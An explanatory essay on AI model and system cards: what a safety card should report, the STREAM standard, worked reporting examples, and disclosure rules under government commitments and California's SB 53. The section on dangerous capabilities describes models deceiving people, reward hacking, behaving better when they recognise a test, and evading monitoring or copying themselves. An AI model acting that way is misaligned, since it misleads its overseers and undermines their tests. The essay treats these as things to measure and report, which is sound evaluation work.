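# Missing safety documentation at frontier AI releases: what a system card should contain and what its absence shows

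## What model cards and system cards are

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes a single model's intended uses, test results, and limits. A system card is longer and also covers the product around the model, the measures that limit misuse, and the developer's reasons for thinking the release acceptable. Either document counts as a safety card if it contains the results of safety testing at release, whatever its title.

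Model cards and system cards matter most for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws identify these models by training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. People outside the company usually cannot inspect a frontier model's training or repeat the company's own tests, so the card is their main source of information about both. Yet developers have released some frontier models with no card, or with one that came late or described a different version. Judging such a case requires knowing when a card normally appears and who vouches for it.

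### From training to public release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then adjusts its behaviour in further rounds of training. The developer saves the model's state many times along the way, and each saved state is called a checkpoint, or snapshot. Some are only ever used inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse or harm, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or restricting access.

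Testers need that version for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If the model refuses, testers learn about its refusal training but not about how much help it could have given. They also have to try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. In its automated biology tests, Anthropic gave the model tools, studied the failures, rewrote the prompts, and reported the highest score that any snapshot reached.

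Developers run some tests on an earlier version of a model than the one they release. Anthropic did this for expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for harmful help, because the work took so long. It inferred from automated scores that the earlier snapshot and the released model had comparable capabilities. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company gave an early snapshot to external evaluators, which are organizations outside the developer that test the model, such as government institutes or research groups. xAI's own results are for the final deployed checkpoint unless noted otherwise.

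Employees may already be using a model when its card is published. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, the company's first of this kind, meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage its infrastructure. The card is dated 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

Many developers then run a limited preview with a chosen group of users. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page, the company previewed the image generator with a small number of trusted users, slowly added more, and opened a beta in July 2022. The card can include findings from the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card* (2023), for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, has a section on lessons from early access, including work with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for visually impaired people.

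General availability (GA) means that any customer who accepts the terms can use the model. The date can differ between services. In its card of 7 April 2026, xAI described Grok 4.20 as already public in its web and mobile apps, whereas Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page gives 14 April as the release date on that service and "GA" as the launch stage. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page labels a later xAI model "Preview". The release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is final because the developer cannot recall the copies.

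A developer may sell one model as several variants under different names, such as a "Pro" mode that uses more computation per answer. A single card may cover more than one variant. For example, Anthropic refers readers of its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page to one system card for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents together, and xAI tested the single-agent mode unless it stated otherwise.

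The developer writes the safety card towards the end of this sequence, when most of the test results are in. Anthropic's stated practice is to publish one with each major model release. It is harder to generalise about who signs off. Large developers often have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, specialists write up their findings and gather internal comments. A Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on how the new model changes the company's assessment of risk. xAI refers to its own framework in the Grok 4.20 card but names no person or office that approved the release. It uses an unspecified "we" when judging that the model does not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations.

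A card's text can change after publication. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card a day after the date on the card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list shows an "updated" date beside many entries. Readers may therefore need an older copy to see what was public on release day.

### How a two-page record became a system card

The model card began as something much shorter, with a different worry behind it. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and they had found it only after the systems were in use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that a record of one or two pages should accompany each released model, much as a datasheet accompanies an electronic component. (The paper appeared at a conference in January 2019, and many later works cite it under that year.)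 They suggested nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may change performance, such as demographic group, camera type or lighting
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The central part of the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed was the analysis of results for separate groups and combinations of groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. In their sample card for a smile detector, the share of "smiling" verdicts that were wrong was much higher for older men than for any other group. Their other sample card covered a toxic-comment classifier whose first version performed poorly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian" and whose fifth version did better. They concluded that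 every new release needs an updated card.

Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that a card for one model explains little about a product that combines many, and introduced a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, set out the design: a diagram of the components, a model card for each model, and a walk-through with an example input. Meta later published 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2023).

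OpenAI adopted the term "system card" and changed what it covered. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the company credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that the "system" includes use policies, access controls and monitoring. OpenAI was describing one large model with controls around it, whereas Meta had described a collection of models that together order a feed. Most system cards for language models have followed OpenAI's pattern. The subject matter has also shifted away from bias, which was the original reason for the model card. The Mythos Preview card has its bias tests in an appendix, and the Grok 4.20 card has none.

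Developers have since used the two terms inconsistently. xAI titled its Grok 4.20 document "System Card" but called it "this model card" a few lines below. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contains findings on five areas of severe risk, which Anthropic would put in a system card, and leaves further detail to a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) regard as functional equivalents of system cards in *Blueprints of Trust*. On Google Cloud, "model card" refers to an entry in a product catalogue. Even a developer's own model card may not be mainly about safety, since xAI says the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 model card is to describe the model's capabilities.

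Section names within these documents vary just as much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone. An outsider looking for a safety card therefore has to search by content. Regulation adds two more document names. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice send a safety and security report, called a Model Report, to the EU AI Office, which oversees such models.

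### Two cards with the same date

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card and xAI's Grok 4.20 card, both dated 7 April 2026, give a fair idea of how much these documents vary in length. The Mythos Preview card is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), while the Grok 4.20 card is eight pages, including references.

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview without making the model generally available, which it had never done before. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, and Anthropic judged that wide access could speed up attacks. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The company still considered the card worth publishing, partly to inform the release of later models. According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible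 Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

The length of each section in this document only loosely reflects its importance. The chapter on cyber capabilities, the main reason for the restricted release, is seven pages long, with more detail in a separate technical post. The alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends, takes up about 90 pages, and a study of the model's possible welfare takes up nearly 40. The document's 244 pages do not contain the full case on risk, which also relies on a general Risk Report and a supplement on misalignment.

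xAI's card has room for the results and a few lines of interpretation. The model answered almost none of the harmful requests in the company's internal chat test. On AgentHarm, a public set of malicious tasks for models that can act through tools, the violation rate was 30 per cent, which xAI summarised as refusing "most requests". Its conclusion on cyberattacks is one sentence long: the model did not exceed the current frontier on a single benchmark, so xAI did not believe that it substantially increased the risk.

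A card can also be short because it refers readers to another card. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card is nine pages long because Google DeepMind refers readers to the card for the preceding model, Gemini 3 Pro, for training data, known limitations, safety policies and mitigations. Judging whether a short card lacks detail therefore requires reading the documents it refers to.

### Readers and authors

Customers want to know whether the model suits their purpose. For a bank or hospital building on a model, Sidhpurwala and colleagues stress the prohibited uses, measured reliability and known weaknesses, since these show where a person should check the output before anyone acts on it. Google DeepMind expanded its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) with such builders in mind, adding more on training data, distribution and intended uses.

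Researchers need to know which checkpoint the developer tested, with which tools and prompts, and how it scored the answers. Without that they cannot repeat a test or compare two models. Regulators need the same facts in a consistent form across companies and versions, and Mamirov and colleagues argue that current practice does not provide this. Journalists have a few days at most and need claims they can check with someone else. Ars Technica qualified its report of Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview with the words "Whatever the truth of this claim". A reporter can do little more when the evidence comes from the company and the public cannot use the model.

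All of these readers depend on a document the developer wrote about its own product. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and decides what to publish. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, they wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity. They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended third-party audits as a complement.

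Outside testing does less to ease the problem when its results reach the public through the same card. xAI does not name the third parties that tested Grok 4.20 or report what they found. Anthropic included findings on model welfare from Eleos AI Research and had to correct them the next day to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Such an error is easy to spot only when the outside group has written its own report, as Eleos had.

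A card can still be useful when the model's developer writes it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic disclosed that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and that its judgements relied increasingly on subjective impressions. A company has little to gain from inventing such admissions, so they are more credible than its reassurances. Published reassurances still give outsiders specific claims to test.

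## What a safety card should contain

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what a card should contain, but none covers everything an outsider needs to judge one release. Mamirov and colleagues scored documentation against a table of 36 entries. Weapons risks and cyber risk carry five points each out of 100, but the table has no entry for external evaluators or for the reasons behind a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) goes into far more detail about a single kind of test. The items below combine these lists with a few others and apply regardless of what local law requires.

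### The model and its release

A card should identify the model version and each variant it describes, and the checkpoint behind each test result. If the developer tested only an earlier checkpoint, McCaslin and colleagues want an estimate of how its capabilities differ from those of the released model. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a reassuring score came from an early checkpoint, which is often less capable than the released model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, adds a question about earlier versions that the developer tested without reporting the results.

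The card should also list each access channel, such as an app, a programming interface (API) or a download, with its release date and who may use it. Readers need the dates to check whether the card came out on time, so the half point out of 100 that Mamirov and colleagues give the release date seems too little. They need the channels to tell which safeguards apply, because a filter on the developer's servers doesn't affect a downloaded copy. McCaslin and colleagues also ask for a forecast of how much more capability users might get out of the model over the next three to six months, and over 12 to 24 months as well if its weights are open.

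For training data, a card should list the main sources, describe how the developer filtered them, including whether it removed hazardous biology, and give the date at which the data end, called the cutoff. The cutoff helps a reader judge whether the model might have seen a public test and its answers during training. If it had, its score may partly reflect memory, which would exaggerate the model's danger on a biology exam and could exaggerate its safety on a test of refusals. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a fuller record, called data provenance, which traces where the data came from and how they changed, with digital signatures to expose tampering.

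A safety card should list the model's intended and prohibited uses, mainly so that readers can compare them with the tests. For example, if a company sells a model that runs commands on a customer's computer, tests of the model's refusals in a chat window cover only part of the product. Customers also use the list to see where inappropriate use would expose them to extra liability, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues note. Without the list, the developer can claim that any later harm came from a use it never intended.

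### Dangerous capabilities and misleading behaviour

Tests for severe harm fall into four main areas. Biological and chemical tests measure whether the model could help someone make or use a weapon, and cyber tests measure whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. AI-research tests measure how much AI development the model could do itself, since that could bring more dangerous models sooner. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both regard a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk. Loss-of-control tests look for abilities a model would need to keep operating against its developer's wishes, such as copying itself or evading monitoring.

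Each result should come with a threat model that describes who might cause the harm, how, and what help they would need from the AI. A test showing that a model gives no useful help to a biology student may be weak evidence about whether it would help a trained virologist. If the card omits an area, it should state whether the developer skipped the tests, considered them irrelevant or withheld the results. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the model did badly or was never tested. *Evaluation Cards* calls unreported tests a "file-drawer" risk and asks which legal or strategic constraints limited publication.

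A card should also report the share of test runs in which the model showed each of three kinds of misleading behaviour. The first is deceiving people, for instance by claiming to have finished a task it never did. The second is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The third is recognising that it is being tested. The card should also report what changed when testers made the test look more like ordinary use.

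These figures affect how far readers can trust every other result. A model will look safer than it is if it behaves better when it recognises a test, and more capable than it is if it exploits scoring flaws. Without the figures, readers don't know in which direction the other scores might be wrong. Yet developers lost more points on deception than on any other safety entry in Mamirov and colleagues' scoring, with 148 of a possible 200 lost across 50 models. They lost 124 points on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 on child safety. Language models did the scoring from web searches, so some of the "missing" tests may be in documents that the searches did not find.

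### Safeguards, outside testers and known failures

A safety card should report how often each safeguard lets harmful requests through and how often it blocks harmless ones, because a list of safeguards is of little use without these failure rates.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card has a good way of reporting what gets past the image generator's filters. One filter checks the user's prompt and another checks the finished image. OpenAI took images that an automated grader had found, by consensus of ten judgements, to breach its policy. It then defined separate measures for the share caught by each filter, by the prompt filter but not the image filter, and by at least one of the two. Suppose the image filter catches 80 of 100 such images and the prompt filter catches 60, including 50 that the image filter also catches. Together they catch 90, so the prompt filter adds ten. A reader could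 not work that out from the rates of 80 and 60 per cent alone.

The card should also list the safeguards active during each capability test and how much effort testers put into getting around them, for example in hours of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards, partly because the version without them is not always more capable. In an OpenAI card they cite, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests. They suspect that training a model to stop refusing can damage its performance.

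A card should name its external evaluators and state which checkpoint they received, what kind of access they had and for how long, and whether they could publish without the developer's approval. "External testing" could mean two days with a chat window or two months with a version that never refuses, and the second deserves far more trust. *Evaluation Cards* also recommends reporting when each audience received the results. An evaluator that reports after launch cannot have influenced the decision to launch. If the card mentions only "third parties", the reader has nobody to contact and no independent report to look for.

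For each known failure, a card should describe what triggers it and how often it happens, so that customers can prepare. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose giving each fixed flaw a public identifier, like the CVE numbers that security teams use for flaws in ordinary software. If the card lists no failures, customers will discover them through harm to their own users.

### The release decision and later changes

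A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer has said it will take further steps, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release. The card should state each threshold, say whether the developer set it before testing, and explain which results counted most in the decision. McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the conclusion. They point to past releases in which the staff had only hours or days.

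A reader can use this information to follow the developer's reasoning and look for its weakest step. If a card omits it, the reader may not know whether any score would have stopped the release, even when the card includes a full set of scores.

A card needs a changelog that records the date of each change, the old and new wording, and any update to the model under the same name. Mamirov and colleagues found that major model updates rarely led to matching changes in the documentation, and that version records were haphazard or absent. A changelog lets readers reconstruct what was public on release day. Without one, a test that the developer added three weeks after release looks as if it had been in the card from the start.

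### How to report a single test result

A reader can do little with a bare percentage. STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, sets out what should accompany it. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, for chemical and biological capabilities. Its authors work at research groups including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and they revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

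- threat relevance (three criteria): what the test measures, which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and a sample question with an answer
- construction and scoring (nine): the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how human or automated graders worked
- elicitation (three): the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits
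- performance (three): the average or best score, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other conditions
- baseline (five): how people did on the same test, who they were and what time and resources they had, or the reason for having no human comparison and what the developer used instead
- interpretation (five): the conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, likely progress in the near future, the time for review, and any disagreements

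A card earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Half a point requires everything on a minimum list, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list. Graders score every benchmark separately, except on interpretation, which they can score once for the whole card. Only information in the card counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears in the paper that introduced the benchmark but not in the card.

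McCaslin and colleagues regard a card as insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion. Meeting this demanding standard would not show that a model is safe, because STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, not its quality. The effort of reporting is also a fair concern. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposed format, says its practical value depends on keeping that effort manageable. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to all their criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also offer developers a three-page template.

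An invented example shows how much the details can matter. A developer gives its model 150 descriptions of laboratory procedures that went wrong and asks it to find the fault in each. A bad report of the result might read:

> On our internal biology test, the model scored 54 per cent and human experts scored 64 per cent. The model is below expert level, so we consider the risk low.

A good report of the same test would be longer:

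> This test measures whether the model could help a science graduate without laboratory experience to carry out virology procedures. It has 150 short-answer questions, and the appendix contains a typical one with the name of the virus removed. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with a virologist on 93 of a sample of 100. We tested the released checkpoint and a version of it that we had trained not to refuse. Both could search the web and use up to 30,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer. We refined the prompt on 20 separate practice questions, then ran the full test five times on each version. The released checkpoint averaged 54 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 46 to 62). It refused the same 30 questions every time, and we counted refusals as wrong. The version without refusals averaged 68 per cent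 (61 to 75), and at least one of its five answers was right on 80 per cent of the questions. Twelve virologists with doctorates took the same test in six hours, with web search but no AI, and averaged 64 per cent (57 to 71). Before we tested the model, we sent two thresholds to a government institute. A score below 50 per cent would rule out the capability, and a score at or above the experts' average would lead us to apply stronger safeguards. The version without refusals passed the second threshold. Its interval extends below 64 per cent, so we cannot be sure that it matches the experts, but we have applied the safeguards.

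The 54 per cent in the bad report is accurate, but a fifth of the questions count as wrong only because the model refused them. The model got 81 of the other 120 right, or 67.5 per cent, which is almost the score of the version without refusals. Someone who got around the refusals would therefore have roughly expert-level help. The 80 per cent score is relevant to someone who can try several answers and see which works. Both reports describe the same test, but the bad one concludes that the risk is low, while the good one leads to stronger safeguards.

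The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/150), or 0.038, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 7.5 percentage points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. Repeating the test narrows the interval only slightly if the model tends to get the same questions right each time. With 15 questions, the margin would be about 24 points, and the comparison with experts would be almost worthless.

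The card should also include the date on which the developer set the threshold, because a developer that has already seen a score of 68 per cent can find a reason to set it at 70.

### What STREAM found in three real cards

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it tallies, eight were fully met by at least one card for at least one test, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any card. None of the cards gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have overturned its conclusion.

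No test came close to meeting all the criteria. The best-reported test in each card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and five of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison flatters the model.)

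The o3 card shows why the answer format matters. OpenAI ran SecureBio's virology test as a multiple-choice exam with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent. SecureBio later ran the test in the format it recommends, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The two models may have tied in OpenAI's results because its version of the exam was too easy to separate them. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI had released the card, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

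For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example questions. Readers cannot tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a series of steps, which would have quite different implications for the risk.

All three reviewers helped write STREAM, and they selected cards that were among the most detailed of their time. Other cards from early 2025 would probably have done worse. Later ones may do better, since the reviewers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

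### What error rates from real use add

A benchmark uses questions that the testers chose, and its results may not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's card for its image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows what other evidence can add. OpenAI released the classifier on 16 November 2026 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, 2026). The classifier scores images so that human reviewers know which to look at first. It is itself a safeguard, of a kind that a frontier model's card might mention in a single line.

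OpenAI trained and evaluated its child-safety model on restricted data from past cases, in partnership with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with between 84.5 and 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the card. An abusive image tagged as Black was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. A single overall rate would have concealed this difference. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original proposal for model cards, co-wrote the article, so its praise for the card is unsurprising.

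A platform that knows about the gap can compensate for it, for example by lowering the score at which it sends images to human reviewers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* likewise argues that a team unaware of a system's gaps cannot build adequate safeguards. Nobody can say whether competing classifiers are better or worse, because their developers publish no cards.

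The share of alerts that are false depends on how common abuse is among the images on a given platform, so detection rates alone do not show it. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. If 1,000 of 100,000 images are abusive, it raises 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones. If only ten are abusive, it raises nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

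A safety card therefore also needs figures from real use. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that, in a test on images from live services, human reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's alerts as previously unknown abuse material. IT之家's *OpenAI 推出儿童性虐待内容检测工具，加强儿童网络安全防护* reports that one flagged case in four led to a ban at invideo AI, an outside partner. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because a ban is a different outcome from a reviewer's confirmation and the images came from different places. A company deciding how many reviewers to hire would need to know which figure is closer to its own situation.

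Press coverage of the release also shows why a card must define its measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported that the classifier could send reviewers 48 per cent fewer images than OpenAI's existing system while finding about as much abuse. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* applied the same 48 per cent only to images flagged by mistake.

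Only the first version fits OpenAI's other claim, that flagged images are about twice as likely to be abusive. If 52 alerts now include as many abusive images as 100 did before, each alert is 1.9 times as likely to be right. If instead the 48 per cent fall was in false alerts alone, and 72 per cent of the new alerts are right, each alert is about 1.25 times as likely to be right.

### Details that could help attackers

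Developers reasonably object that some of this information could help people who want to cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues agree that a card should leave out detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on critical steps in an attack, and on little-known properties of particular pathogens. Ways of getting around safeguards are also sensitive.

Most of a card's contents are nothing like this. An attacker learns nothing useful from the release date, the number of test runs, the confidence interval or the time that staff had to review the results. Even sensitive items usually have a part that the developer can publish:

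| Item | Suitable for publication | For vetted readers only |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Number, format and difficulty; one example with sensitive words removed | The full set and the model's dangerous answers |
| Elicitation | Types of prompt and tool, computing limits, hours of work | Prompts or training data that brought out dangerous help |
| Attempts to get around safeguards | Number of methods, effort and success rate | The methods that worked |
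| Software flaws the model found | Number and severity | Details of flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| Thresholds | The scores that would change the decision | Reasons that depend on hazardous technical details |

The vetted readers might be a government AI institute or another independent body with the right expertise. STREAM gives a developer credit for a withheld detail if such a body has seen it and the card includes the body's statement about what it saw. The public has to trust that body, so the card should name it and describe the scope of its review. Reed and colleagues suggest that the body could also confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

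A developer can also prove that it set a threshold before testing without revealing the threshold at the time. *Evaluation Cards* mentions publishing a hash, a short code computed from a document. If the developer publishes the hash before testing, a vetted reader can later recompute it from the full document, and a match shows that the developer has not changed the text.

Security is only one reason for leaving things out. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may also withhold elicitation details because they are commercially valuable, and test questions because future models might train on them. These reasons can be legitimate, but they justify different omissions. For instance, a single example question reveals little of a private test. So a card should say which reason applies to each gap.

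Failure rates are the hardest case for disclosure because platforms can use them to decide where to add reviewers, but offenders might use them to find where detection is weak. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies also fear criticism and legal liability, but argue for disclosure anyway because hiding a risk does not remove it and nobody can measure progress without the figures. OpenAI published the classifier's error rates but gives only vetted organisations access to the classifier, so an offender who reads the card cannot easily test images against it.

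## Finding out what the developer had to publish

Whether a developer had to publish a system card depends on what it had promised and which laws applied to it. An outsider can start with the developer's promises to governments, which are short, then read its own framework, and then the law. Governments asked companies to write these frameworks in 2024, and in 2026 California began requiring the largest developers to follow theirs.

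What the developer had to publish depends mostly on a few facts: who developed the model, what the company's revenue was the previous year, how much compute went into training, when and where customers got access, and whether the model is new or a changed version of an old one. Compute is usually the hardest to establish, and a developer may dispute that it has released a frontier model.

### Promises to governments

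EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is close to a promise of a safety card. The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

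The phrase "within scope" is ambiguous. The commitments apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models already released. If "current" means July 2023, almost every flagship model that these companies now sell is in scope. If it means the time of each new release, a company must publish a report only when its new model is more powerful than every model already on the market. The named examples favour the first reading but do not settle the question.

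The companies also meant the commitments to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A company could now argue that newer laws have replaced them. The commitments set no deadline for a report and no penalty for failing to publish one.

More developers signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The first 16 included xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, and MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. xAI was not among the seven companies of 2023, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are on neither list.

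The firmest promise in the Seoul text is that each company would publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

The wording on individual models is looser. Signatories affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities" and limitations, as part of current best practice. They also promised to be public about how they assess and manage risks. They may withhold details that would make harm more likely, and commercial secrets if the damage from revealing them would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so a company that publishes its card two months after the model's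 release has not clearly broken the commitment.

A White House accord of September 2026, signed by leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, is also voluntary. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies will hold themselves to "robust internal controls". A commitment to internal controls does not require a company to publish a system card.

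### The developer's own framework

A developer's safety framework may contain a more specific promise than either government document. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers' policies with the EU's Code of Practice. It listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai, then called Zhipu.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

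All five of those frameworks were dated between April and September 2025, and developers have since replaced some of them. An outsider needs the version in force on the day of the release, because the developer had to follow that one.

Two passages matter most when a card is missing. The first is any promise to publish results for each release, rather than only to assess the model internally. The second is the rule for modified models, which determines when the company has to repeat its assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a useful comparison. It is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU's Code and also on SB 53, and has separate headings for the contents of model reports and for updates to them. A real framework that covers neither topic leaves the company a lot of freedom.

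### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and sets a firm date for publishing a document about each model, which neither set of government commitments does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The law is therefore strict about publication but leaves most of the content to the developer.

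The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two levels of duty. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The compute total includes later adjustments to the model as well as the original training run, so a developer can't get under the threshold by describing a new variant as a small training job on top of an existing model.

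Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with seven basic items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
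- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its framework

**When the report is due.** The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". The act allows no grace period, so a developer that deploys a model and says the card will follow next week has not complied.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Access for an outside testing group therefore does not trigger the duty to publish, but a preview for selected customers appears to, even if general release is months away. On that reading, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report even for the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which did come with a system card.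 Use by the company's own staff is not deployment, and a large developer reports on the risks of such use confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services.

**Which changes count.** The same deadline applies to "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, but the act doesn't define the phrase. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so each company writes its own test. A company whose framework counts any measurable rise in dangerous capabilities will owe reports far more often than one whose framework counts only a new training run.

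An outsider has to find that passage and apply it to the release. If a large developer's framework has no such passage, it does not meet the act's requirements. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so the phrase may have no published definition for them.

**A system card can serve as the transparency report.** The act treats a developer as compliant if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". The document's title and length make no difference. Even a 200-page card would fall short if it omitted the extent of third-party involvement.

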